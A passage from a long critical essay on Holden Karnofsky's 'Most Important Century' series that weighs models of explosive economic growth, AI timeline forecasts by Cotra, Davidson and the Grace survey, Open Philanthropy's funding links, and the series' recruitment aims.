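| 0.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | after 500 years |
| 0.5 | 4 | infinite | after 100 years |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | after 50 years |

No real economy can become infinite, so the equation has to stop applying at some point, probably because energy or materials run short. The question is how fast growth gets before then. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate for the world economy. In the example with e = 0.5, growth passes 30 percent after about 93 years.

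The result depends on e being above zero, which in turn depends on how much harder new ideas become to find and how many more researchers each advance funds. Davidson uses the equation dA/dt = A^φ × X, where A is productivity, X is research effort and φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. A φ below 1 means that ideas are getting harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more researchers. He cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of φ = −2.1 for the United States, based on about 80 years of data. At that value, research effort has to grow 3.1 times as fast as productivity to keep growth steady.

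Suppose that research effort rises in proportion to A^m. Then e equals φ + m − 1, and with φ at −2.1 it is positive only if m is above 3.1. Each 1 percent rise in productivity would have to bring in more than 3.1 percent more researchers. Human populations in rich countries do not grow this way. The number of AI systems might, because their owners can spend income on more of them, and it can keep growing even when discoveries slow. Davidson finds that if machines can do all the work of producing both goods and ideas, growth accelerates whatever the value of φ.

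But PASTA, by definition, automates research and not the whole economy. According to the summary on Cold Takes, standard growth models imply that any technology that fully automated innovation would send productivity to infinity this century. This is stronger than Davidson's finding. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a shorter version for general readers, Davidson writes that the models predict an explosion for realistic values when AI automates both research and production, but only for some realistic values when it automates research alone. He discusses a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which AI does all the research while people still make the goods. In that model, growth slows if φ is below zero.

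Davidson's best reply is that working out how to automate a task is itself research, so automated researchers could go on to automate factories and services. He also notes that φ looks much higher in the fields most important for making more AI, at about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. Ideas in those fields could multiply AI systems quickly even if the rest of science became harder. Both replies are reasonable, but they add a step to Karnofsky's argument, because PASTA would have to turn designs into working robots and factories before the whole economy took off.

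### What Roodman and Davidson concluded

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, Roodman fitted a growth model of this type to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Extended into the future, the curve reaches infinity in about 2047. According to Davidson, the model's median date for the first year of 30 percent growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

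As a reason for caution, Roodman himself noted that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

The same change undermines Roodman's projection. His model assumes that more output leads to more people, which stopped being true in rich countries generations ago. Davidson points out that such models imply that growth should already be about 7 percent a year, while the world economy had grown about 3.5 percent a year over the previous 20 years. His alternative model keeps the accelerating mechanism but starts from the actual growth rate, which delays the projected explosion by about 40 years.

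The loop may not explain the past, either. Estimates of ancient output are poor, and growth may not have accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500. Most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single change around the Industrial Revolution, and the mechanisms in those papers give less reason to think that AI would speed growth up again. As evidence for the loop, Davidson cites Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. The regions rank in the same order by early population as by technology in 1500, a match that would happen by chance only one time in 120. But larger regions also had a greater variety of plants, animals and minerals, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of that variety from the effect of having more inventors.

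Roodman (2026) later set this work out in a formal paper. The model treats history as a path with random shocks, and in it an explosion is "all but inevitable", again with a median year of 2047. Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Only about a fifth should fall there if the model is well calibrated, so the record is smoother than the model predicts, possibly because reconstructions of ancient output smooth over booms and famines. The model projects from past output and contains no direct evidence about what AI can do. Roodman also draws a more modest lesson from it, that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

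Davidson's forecast is far less dramatic than Roodman's curve. He puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10 percent or more, combining a chance of over 30 percent that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance of over one third that it then causes explosive growth. His central estimate was higher, at around 25 percent, though he says it is not stable, and the full report gives about 30 percent. His central estimate for stagnation, in which the world economy takes about 50 years to double, was around 40 percent. Davidson's report is the main economic study behind the series, yet he thought stagnation more likely than explosive growth. Karnofsky, who had prompted the study, needs explosive growth only to be a serious possibility, and Davidson's estimates support that.

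Other economists were more sceptical. In the survey that Davidson considered the most comprehensive, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. But the organisers showed them only 20th-century figures and didn't ask about advanced AI, so the survey is weak evidence about what would happen if research were automated. Davidson gives more weight to seven tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who checked American data up to 2014, such as wages and the price of capital, for early signs of explosive growth. Five tests showed no movement towards it, and the other two showed movement so slow that it would take until about 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth by 2040, but not his probability for the second half of the century.

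### Almost everything is not everything

In October 2021 Karnofsky described full automation as the weakest point in the series. AI might do 99 percent of what science needs, but the last 1 percent could still hold back progress. It might propose experiments that it can't run, or run them and then fail to get regulators' approval. He adds that experts who forecast machines able to do every task may be imagining something slightly less capable, which would have a much smaller effect.

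If a research project takes 100 days and AI reduces 90 of them to nothing, the remaining ten days make the project ten times as fast, and no improvement in the AI can speed it up further. If AI instead does its nine tenths of the work 100 times as fast as people do, the project goes about nine times as fast. Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is ten times today's growth rate. So if a tenth of research stays at human speed, even perfect AI in the other nine tenths barely raises growth to the threshold and cannot raise it further.

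The economist Benjamin Jones makes the same argument about the economy as a whole in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* When some work speeds up, spending moves to whatever is still slow, such as fixing a broken limb or getting across town. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Productivity like this has made corn so cheap that agriculture has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of percent. The number of calculations a given sum buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year, yet economic growth has not sped up. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a million more of them would not get anyone across town sooner and might cause traffic jams.

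Davidson and Jones tried to settle the matter with a number. If AI became infinitely good at half of all the tasks in the economy, Jones calculated, income per person would go up by 50 percent. Davidson made it fourfold. They differ over how easily people can make up for a shortage of one thing with plenty of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If s is the share of tasks that AI cannot improve and σ is the elasticity, with σ below 1, output can rise at most by a factor of

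(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)).

Davidson uses an elasticity of two thirds. Jones does not state his, but his answer implies about 0.37. The research project above corresponds to an elasticity of one half. The formula also shows how much the two economists' answers would differ if AI covered more of the economy.

| Share of tasks AI cannot improve | Jones (σ ≈ 0.37) | Research project (σ = 0.5) | Davidson (σ ≈ 0.67) |
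|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| One tenth | 3.8 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| One hundredth | 15 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Ten years of 30 percent annual growth multiplies output about 14-fold. Under Jones's assumption, AI would have to take over about 99 percent of tasks to make that possible, while under Davidson's, taking over 90 percent would allow more than 17 years of such growth. Economists can try to measure the quantity on which Jones and Davidson disagree, but measurements from today's economy may be a poor guide to one in which machines do most of the work.

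Jones also rejects the argument from precedent. Davidson had noted that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3 to 3 percent, and might do so again. Jones replies that the ratio depends entirely on the starting figure. If ancient growth was close to zero, the same reasoning would make almost any future rate seem possible. He thinks history clearly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted some of this but pointed out that a sceptic in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss growth of 3 percent, and would have been wrong. His reply is a good reason not to rule out 30 percent in advance, but it doesn't show that such growth should be expected.

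Sustained growth of 30 percent a year is very hard to picture, because over 25 years it would multiply income about 700 times, which Jones rounds up to 1,000. Davidson suggested that much of the increase could come from giving everyone what the rich already have. Raising average world income this way from about $10,000 a year to $1 million would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth. Jones answered that poor countries already fail to adopt existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no explanation of how AI would solve those problems. He found a limited period of 30 percent growth, such as a decade, more plausible than a century of it.

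### Experiments, politics and a smaller loop

Physical experiments are a harder problem than a shortage of researchers, because more thinking does not always shorten them. Jones writes that if an AI physicist needs a larger particle collider to choose between its theories, everyone will have to wait quite a while for the result. Davidson counts slow experiments and the extraction of raw materials among the strongest objections to explosive growth. Better theories might reduce the number of experiments scientists need, and simulations might replace some. How many experiments this would save is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between software, chemistry and medicine.

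People may also choose to slow automation down. Doctors, lawyers and unionised government workers have reasons to resist systems that would replace them, and regulators can require a human signature. Davidson replies that one country willing to automate would be enough, since others would have to copy it or let it dominate the world economy. He puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30 percent growth at less than half. That estimate has a thin basis, because he admits he had spent very little time on the question, even though it is the most important objection to the argument.

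Karnofsky's different answer is that AI need not automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. Energy, materials and computing power would then grow explosively even if haircuts and hospital care did not. This avoids much of Jones's argument about prices, because a country or a misaligned AI with a vast supply of robots could change the world without much raising measured income per person. But people or machines would still have to dig the mines, build the factories and find out whether the new designs work.

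Karnofsky admits that he has not shown in detail how AI could do all this without being held up, and he hopes someone will examine the question more closely. He expects such an examination to support him, partly because of many conversations in which he judged how well informed people were and how much sense they made. He acknowledges that this is less reliable than a list of the activities AI could automate. Readers who weren't in those conversations can't give them much weight.

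### Reading the evidence from AI companies

Jones wrote in his review that he did not see machine learning as anywhere close to taking over general cognitive work. That part of his case looks weaker now, since by 2026 AI companies were publishing measures of how much of their own research AI leads. But his argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on it, and Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works, found no sustained doubling of its pace of research.

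The two findings are compatible. In the research project calculation, AI has to remove half of the total time before the pace doubles. A company could hand a large share of its tasks to AI and still not double its pace if its staff spent the saved time checking results, or if experiments had to wait for computers. A measure of AI-led work is also very different from a measure of PASTA when people choose the problems and decide which answers to trust, and AI research is only one of the sciences that PASTA would have to cover.

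The absence of a doubling does not refute Karnofsky either, because most of the gain in that calculation comes from automating the last few tasks. Automating the first half of the work doubles the pace, while going from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit from ten times the original pace to 100 times. If PASTA is possible, research could therefore seem only moderately faster until quite late. The early figures would look much the same if the last few tasks took decades to automate.

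## The forecast that such AI arrives this century

Automated research would make this century special only if it arrived before the century ended. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky estimates "more than a 10% chance we'll see transformative AI within 15 years (by 2036)". He puts the chance at about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, leaving about a one-third chance that it arrives later or never. Two other posts in the series repeat these figures, but for something close enough to PASTA to count as transformative.

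Karnofsky set these numbers by judgment rather than by formula. In a follow-up for sceptical readers, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would usually translate mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65 percent, but he lowered it to 50 percent here because he thinks such an unusual claim carries some burden of proof. He also gives the range of estimates he could sympathise with.

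| By | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | over 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

His figure for 2036 is the bottom of his range, so it is a minimum and not a best guess.

He based these dates on the price of computing power rather than on a trend in what AI can do. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), he argues that nobody knows how to draw such a trend. Computers beat the best humans at chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats, and he often heard one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it minor. He wanted something measurable that changes before the effects appear. In January 2020, for example, anyone could see how fast COVID-19 cases were multiplying, although hospitals were not yet full.

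### The price of training a brain-sized model

Karnofsky found the forecast in his colleague Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) the most informative. Cotra used a method known as biological anchors to estimate what it would cost to train an AI system as large as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and then when someone could afford to do so.

The first step in Karnofsky's summary is to estimate how large the AI model would need to be. Cotra treats each synapse, a connection between brain cells, as equivalent to one parameter, a number in an AI model that training adjusts. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3, the largest well-known language model when she wrote, had 175 billion parameters, less than 0.2 percent as many. Since engineers may design less efficiently than evolution did, she allows for a model ten times the size of the brain.

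The cost of training also depends on how long the task takes. A model learns by making a huge number of attempts, and longer tasks require more computation per attempt. A million tries at a one-hour task need 3,600 times as much computation as a million tries at a one-second task. But a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step, without training on full essays. Whether scientific research breaks down into short steps like this makes an enormous difference to the cost, and the report's technical reviewers found this the most contentious part.

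At 2021 prices, training the oversized model on tasks that take days, weeks or months would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected computing to get cheaper and AI companies' budgets for training a model to grow to $1 trillion or more. A $1 trillion budget would still be a million times too small at those prices, so the price of computing would have to halve about 20 times, or once every two years or so, for a company to afford the training by 2060. If training on shorter tasks is enough, companies could afford it much sooner.

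Cotra ran several versions and weighted them. In the most demanding version, developers need as many computations as all animals in history have performed, which still gives about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, she reserved a 10 percent probability for the possibility that every version underestimates the computing needed. Karnofsky summarizes the combined result as over 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls her original estimates as slightly earlier, with roughly 15 percent by 2036 and 50 percent by about 2050.

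The obvious objection is that something other than computing power may be the bottleneck. Developers also need training data, experiments and a way to let an AI system practise science millions of times, and today's methods may lack an idea nobody has had yet. Karnofsky accepts most of this. He thinks people will almost certainly not build transformative AI by the method in the forecasting model, which he uses only to set rough limits. He argues that by 2060 developers will be "swimming in compute" and will have had 40 years to solve the other problems, so anyone who puts the chance of transformative AI by then below 25 percent should explain what would delay developers.

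Cotra's method is a good answer to people who think computers will stay too weak. It is much less effective against those who think a basic idea is missing, because cheap computing is little guide to when someone will have that idea. Karnofsky replies that such critics had failed to say in advance which tasks would defeat AI, and that more money and talent would help to find whatever was missing. Both are reasons to doubt the critics, but neither shows when the missing idea would be found. An unexpected discovery could also bring transformative AI much earlier than the model implies, so the method does not set a firm earliest or latest date.

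### What AI researchers expected

An advantage of the survey Karnofsky relies on is that its respondents did not work for him. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. Most of them estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Karnofsky reads the results as a probability of about 20 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and 70 percent by 2100, very close to his own figures.

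But the answers depended heavily on the wording. A smaller group was asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues call the two questions logically similar, but this group gave a 50% chance only after 122 years, in 2138. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass humans at all tasks in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74.

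Karnofsky concludes that the respondents weren't thinking very hard. He may well be right, as a third of them said they had given the timing little or very little thought. But that is a reason to put less weight on the whole survey, including the answer that matches his forecast. The survey also gives his forecast less support on the question closest to PASTA, which was when machines would be able to take over the job of AI researcher. The middle estimate was about 2104, just outside this century, according to a passage of Cotra's report that Karnofsky quotes in a footnote.

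Some of the survey's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The respondents expected robots to fold laundry as fast as shop staff by about 2022, which was too early. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, but language models could do that several years sooner. They seem to have underestimated progress in language and overestimated progress in robotics, and PASTA would probably need both abilities.

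### Forecasts from almost no information

Tom Davidson tried to forecast AI using as little information about it as possible. Karnofsky describes the method as imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much effort people have put in and that they have not yet succeeded. Davidson asks what this person should expect next.

There is a standard rule for problems of this kind. If something has failed to happen in each of n years, the chance that it also fails to happen in the next m years is

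(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 65 years of failure by 2021, the chance of another 15 years of failure is 66/81, so the chance of success by 2036 is about 18 percent. However, the rule starts from a 50 percent chance of success in the first year, which nobody should have given AI in 1956. If the first-year chance was 1 in 100, the chance of success by 2036 falls to about 8 percent.

Davidson's more elaborate version also counts researchers and computing power, both of which have grown quickly. He gives a probability of 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent for 2100. The later figures are well below Karnofsky's, so they do not directly support his forecast, but they show how strong the other evidence must be. Going from 20 percent to two thirds takes a Bayes factor of 8, far less than the millions that the title of the series seemed to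 need. Cotra's model and the survey might together provide a factor of 8, though a reader who distrusts both could reasonably stay closer to Davidson's figure.

Karnofsky also cites Roodman's extension of the long-run growth trend, which implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He presents it as a reason not to dismiss early dates and puts little weight on it as a forecast. That seems right, since the trend had already broken down in rich countries.

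An Open Philanthropy review of old predictions found that expectations for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term prospect. If so, there was one early period of excessive optimism, and much less of a pattern of false alarms than people suggest when they say that experts have always thought human-level AI was just around the corner.

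### Who produced the evidence

| Author | Method | Result | Employer or funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Cost of training a brain-sized model | over 10% by 2036, 50% by 2055, 80% by 2100 | Open Philanthropy (employer) |
| Grace and colleagues | Survey of 352 AI researchers | about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060, 70% by 2100 | Oxford, AI Impacts and Yale (employers); thank Open Philanthropy for support |
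| Davidson | Length and scale of past efforts | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 | Open Philanthropy (employer) |
| Roodman | Extension of the growth trend | explosive growth between 2043 and 2065 | Open Philanthropy (employer) |

Karnofsky's staff produced three of the four lines, as he tells readers. The survey is more independent, but not completely. Its five authors, three of whom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thank that institute, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, for supporting the work.

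Open Philanthropy's grants database confirms that it funded the organisations involved. In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $32,000 in general support for AI Impacts, the small research group where two of the authors worked. It also recommended $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute for research proposals on AI risk. *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists a recommendation of $1,995,425 for the Oxford institute in March 2017, after the researchers had answered the survey but before the paper came out. None of these entries mentions the survey, so they don't show how much of the money, if any, paid for it.

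Most of the support for AI Impacts came later. Open Philanthropy recommended $50,000 in 2020, and *AI Impacts — General Support* records another $364,893 in June 2022, after the series appeared. Further grants of $620,000 for general support and $345,000 for an expert survey brought the total for the five grants to about $1.4 million. An earlier Open Philanthropy report on AI timelines also "leans heavily" on work that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano published at AI Impacts.

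The four lines share colleagues, assumptions and a funder, so they don't count as four separate confirmations. None of this suggests that anyone adjusted a number to please the funder. Davidson's figures are awkward for Karnofsky, and Cotra circulated her report as a draft that did not represent an institutional view.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to check much of the work. Machine-learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's report on growth, and academics who study probability reviewed his report on priors. Nobody outside reviewed Roodman's study or the history of AI hype. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which looked for faults in *AI Timelines*, found his probabilities reasonable in light of the reports he cites and judged the reviewers credible. This gives some reassurance that he summarised the reports fairly, but leaves open whether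 the reports are right.

### The missing field of experts

*AI Timelines* addresses why more experts do not make this forecast. Karnofsky answers that nobody is an expert on the question. It involves machine learning, neuroscience, economic history and probability, and no job or degree covers them all. He would not leave it to AI researchers, because building powerful systems is a different skill from forecasting them. He compares relying on them to relying on oil companies or solar-energy developers to predict climate change.

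He then describes a sceptic who finds the thesis too wild. The sceptic worries that the discussion is "small, homogeneous and insular", and that clever people are telling themselves a flattering story about their place in history. Karnofsky agrees that the group is too small and its members too alike, and says he has felt most of these doubts himself. But he rejects the sceptic's conclusion that we should wait for hundreds or thousands of experts to reach a consensus like the one on climate change.

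One reason to act on the forecast now is that waiting for better evidence could take too long. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently started to rise and climate science did not exist, it would be foolish to wait decades for the science before cutting emissions. This is a fair argument for acting under uncertainty, and a 10 percent chance of an upheaval within 15 years would justify a good deal of preparation, but the argument doesn't make the 10 percent estimate more likely to be correct.

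Karnofsky also thinks publicity is the best way to find out whether he is wrong. He and his colleagues first tried discussing their ideas with AI researchers and economists, but their case was too vague for anyone to rebut. They commissioned the technical reports partly to give critics something clear to criticize. He thinks the hypothesis survived, and he came to believe it more strongly. If the people with the best rebuttals find the subject too silly to discuss, he hopes they will respond once the hypothesis is better known and more influential.

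This worked to some extent. Jones's review of the growth report, for example, contains serious objections that readers can judge for themselves. But publicity attracts supporters as well as critics. An economist who thinks the thesis is nonsense gains little by spending a month on it, while someone who is convinced can build a career on it, especially if the person making the argument also awards grants. The field might therefore become more confident in the argument as it grows, without having examined it any better.

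Finally, Karnofsky argues that anyone who always waits for a consensus will never be early to an important problem. That is true, and a good reason to investigate strange claims. But most fringe claims are false, and waiting for a consensus protects people from believing them. If no field studies a hypothesis, the lack of an expert consensus is not evidence for or against it. Karnofsky's argument justifies taking the forecast seriously and spending money to test it, but not raising the probability from Davidson's 20 percent to two thirds.

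### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Open Philanthropy has since helped fund the field that Karnofsky found missing. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts. It also ran an essay contest on AI timelines and the dangers of advanced AI. This work should bring his forecast more scrutiny, but researchers paid by Open Philanthropy cannot check it with complete independence.

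Cotra brought her own forecast forward in under two years. Her middle date moved from 2050 to 2040, according to a forum post from August 2022.

So far, the critics who thought the forecast too late have been more accurate than those who thought it too early. One reader called Cotra's report the best thing ever written on the subject but worried that the computing power needed would fall faster than she projected. On the other side, Jones's doubts about machine learning have held up less well than his argument about bottlenecks. The survey respondents who expected AI researchers to keep their jobs until 2104 also look too cautious.

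The people with the shortest timelines weren't necessarily right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has criticised Cotra's method at length, made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, he guessed that scaling it up would not be enough to produce general AI. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* cites both in discussing whose expectations have aged worse, and says it isn't obvious that Cotra's have.

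The comparison is also mostly between forecasts. Forecasters read the same news and one another's predictions, so their move towards earlier dates may partly reflect a change in mood. AI has become far more capable since 2021, but it has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Even the outcome in 2036 may be weak evidence about which forecasts were better. Karnofsky puts the probability of transformative AI by that year at 10 percent or more, and his minimum can be compared with a forecast of 50 percent. Arrival by 2036 is five times as probable under the 50 percent forecast. Non-arrival is 90 percent probable under the 10 percent forecast and 50 percent probable under the other, a Bayes factor of only 1.8. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, both Karnofsky and a sceptic who expects none before 2100 could still be right.

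## Why a grantmaker published the argument and what it asked of readers

Open Philanthropy was already recommending grants on the assumption that Karnofsky's forecast might be right, so it could not wait until 2036 to see whose forecast was better. In August 2021, while he was still publishing the series, Karnofsky gave a long interview about his reasons for writing it to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, told listeners that Open Philanthropy was one of the organisation's biggest funders. Karnofsky said that sceptics should be able to examine the funder's reasons, and that too few people saw the world as he did. On his blog he added that he wanted critics to change his mind if he was wrong. Seeking both supporters and critics creates a slight tension, since the people best able to criticise the argument are rarely the best people to recruit.

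### Writing the reasons down

Open Philanthropy's longtermist team had been making very large decisions about money and talent based on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century. The reasoning existed only in conversations, on whiteboards and in shared Google Docs. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that it was driving him crazy to have nowhere to send people when he wanted to explain it. He wrote the series partly because he found the situation odd and thought somebody should fix it, and partly because he thought it "very unhealthy" to make such a bet without giving sceptics anything to criticise.

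The worldview investigations began from this worry. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls joining the funder full-time at the start of 2019, when it was setting up the team he later led. One early summary of what the team was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The phrases stood for when transformative AI would arrive, how quickly it would go from limited to very powerful, how much it would speed up growth, and whether it would end in catastrophe. At an early meeting, the team agreed that a thoughtful person who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers should still be able to understand their views on AI, and either agree or show them where they were wrong.

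Their model was GiveWell, which publishes detailed write-ups of how much good a donation does, such as one that pays for malaria bednets. Donors who care a lot can study the whole analysis, and others can check a few points to see whether the work looks careful. According to Carlsmith, the team knew that most of its potential audience would do neither. They still thought it was worth giving people the chance, partly because it would keep their own thinking honest.

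Carlsmith wrote this almost seven years later, about a project he was proud of, and he showed the post to Open Philanthropy's communications staff before publishing it. But his account matches what Karnofsky said in 2021. The reports also support it, because a funder that only wanted publicity would have had little use for long technical documents, especially one like Davidson's, which gave much lower probabilities than Karnofsky did.

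Ordinary readers found the reports dense and could not easily see how they fitted together, so Karnofsky wrote the series to put the whole argument in one place. Some parts of the argument are less well supported than others. The galactic sense of the title depends on lock-in, but none of the reports that Carlsmith lists under the four phrases is mainly about it. On that step, a sceptic had only Karnofsky's blog posts to criticise, with no technical report behind them.

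### Finding people who shared the view

Karnofsky also told 80,000 Hours that money was not the biggest bottleneck in longtermist work. Open Philanthropy was giving tens of millions of dollars to these causes and had much more available. He doubted that his staff could double the annual total even if they found every good person already in the field. He thought progress was slow largely because "so few people see the world the way we do". Without that view, he said, "it's hard, I think, to be a grantee that we're very excited to fund". He thought it reasonable when Wiblin compared this to looking for people good enough to hire for a team.

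A widely read account of the funder's views could therefore give it more people to fund. In its introduction to the interview, 80,000 Hours wrote that Karnofsky hoped to "encourage more people to join his efforts". Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, repeats the phrase on its website in *Holden Karnofsky on the Most Important Century*. The wording isn't Karnofsky's, but it matches what he said about the shortage of suitable grantees.

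Karnofsky described the path he hoped readers would follow as "avant-garde effective altruism". The jazz that lifelong listeners enjoy most may sound like noise to a newcomer who loves Louis Armstrong. Similarly, he started with cheap bednets, kept asking whether he could help even more, and moved on to factory-farmed animals, then people not yet born, and finally digital people. His account of changing his mind is candid, but it is mostly about who deserves moral concern, so someone could accept every step and still doubt that AI will transform the world this century.

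There is nothing wrong with wanting recruits, since anyone who thinks the world is neglecting a serious danger will want more people to work on it. But a funder in Karnofsky's position has two reasons to be pleased when a reader agrees with him. Agreement seems to confirm the argument, and it also supplies a possible grantee, though the second reason has nothing to do with whether the argument is true.

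### Asking for criticism

On the Cold Takes page that collects the series, Karnofsky says he would like either to get the hypothesis more attention or to "gain more opportunities to be criticized and change my mind". He repeats this in his introduction to the series on the Effective Altruism Forum. Posts in the series end with an invitation to send him comments privately or discuss the post on the forum.

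The forum was a better place to find people who would read a dozen posts and notice an arithmetic mistake than people who thought the whole subject misguided. The people who read Karnofsky's drafts were even closer to him, and included his sister, his wife, his GiveWell co-founder and several colleagues. He particularly thanks a group of "beta readers" for telling him what did and didn't make sense to them. Such feedback helps make an argument clear, but it is not the kind of outside review that Cotra's and Davidson's reports received.

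Within a couple of months of finishing the series, Karnofsky published two posts on its weakest points, full automation and lock-in, which suggests he wasn't only trying to recruit readers.

### Caution and competition

Karnofsky found it very hard to tell readers who accepted the argument what to do about it. He starts *How to make the best of the most important century?* (published 14 September 2021) by ranking the ways the world might pass from human control to something else.

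The worst outcome is a takeover by misaligned AI. The second worst is what Karnofsky calls adversarial technological maturity, in which rival countries or coalitions with very advanced technology race to copy their digital populations and spread through space, or go to war to stop one another. A better outcome would be for countries to negotiate in advance, for example by agreeing how many digital people each could create and where. The best would be for them to coordinate well enough to put off every irreversible step while people worked out what kind of future they wanted. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a period the "Long Reflection".

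Karnofsky then describes two ways of thinking about how to get a good outcome.

| | "Caution" frame | "Competition" frame |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | How and when people develop PASTA | Who develops it first and makes the key decisions |
| Relations between countries | Build trust, for instance through international meetings on AI | Often favours a more adversarial policy |
| Investment in AI | Discourage governments and investors from pouring in money | Encourage it in less authoritarian countries |
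| AI companies | Think hard before publishing research or scaling it up | Speed up the ones with wise leaders |

The two can overlap. Someone worried mainly about safety might want one country to hurry now so that it has enough of a lead to slow down later. But they often lead to opposite actions, and Karnofsky worries that people will favour competition for bad reasons. Helping the good side win is more stirring than preventing an accident that would hurt everyone, and people tend to be overconfident about which side is good. Speeding up a company or country is also exciting and can be lucrative. And people find it easier to fear losing to a rival than to fear a machine with the wrong aims, which sounds like science fiction.

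These are reasons to distrust some supporters of competition, but they don't show that competition is a mistake. Karnofsky's ranking is a better argument for caution. If misaligned AI is the worst outcome and haste makes it more likely, winning the race may not be worth much. That depends on how hard it is to make AI systems do what their makers intend (the alignment problem). Cold Takes cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some thought there was less than a 5 percent chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, and others put it above 95 percent. Karnofsky gives serious weight to both the competition and caution frames and says he does not know which matters more.

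The series might also encourage the kind of race Karnofsky fears. In his post on lock-in, he suggests that the first country to develop PASTA might dominate everyone else. A government that believed this would have a strong motive to develop it first. Karnofsky tries to guard against this by asking readers to take both the alignment problem and the promise of rapid change seriously, but he can't control which part they remember.

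### A call to vigilance and a form to fill in

Karnofsky listed a few things he thought would help on either view. People could do technical research on alignment, study the big strategic questions, or try to give governments better values and more thoughtful decision-makers. They could also spread his basic concerns and build communities around them. He particularly wanted more people who shared those concerns to work in AI companies and governments. He said little about donations because he did not think that even $1 trillion, sent to the right place, would let everyone relax about alignment.

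The last post, Karnofsky's *Call to Vigilance*, therefore asks readers not to rush into doing something and then move on. He writes that someone who discovers a billion-dollar business idea feels like charging ahead, but that his own reaction to the hypothesis is a mixture of "intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". He asks readers to take the safe opportunities available and prepare to do more later, for example by learning about AI or national security, moving their careers in a relevant direction, and meeting others with the same interests. He recommends the effective altruism community as the best place to meet them.

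He also suggests one immediate step, filling in a form about one's skills and interests. Karnofsky explains that in his day job, he or a colleague is often looking for a particular kind of person, perhaps to take a job with a grantee or to advise on a topic. He promises not to sell the information. Although the series appeared on a personal blog, it ends by collecting names that could be useful to Open Philanthropy and the organisations it funded. Readers could see this purpose, and the form is probably the clearest sign that recruitment was a real aim of the series. In June 2024, after leaving Open Philanthropy, he added a note sending people to a similar census by 80,000 Hours, which he thought was more likely to be in active use.

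### The list of research questions

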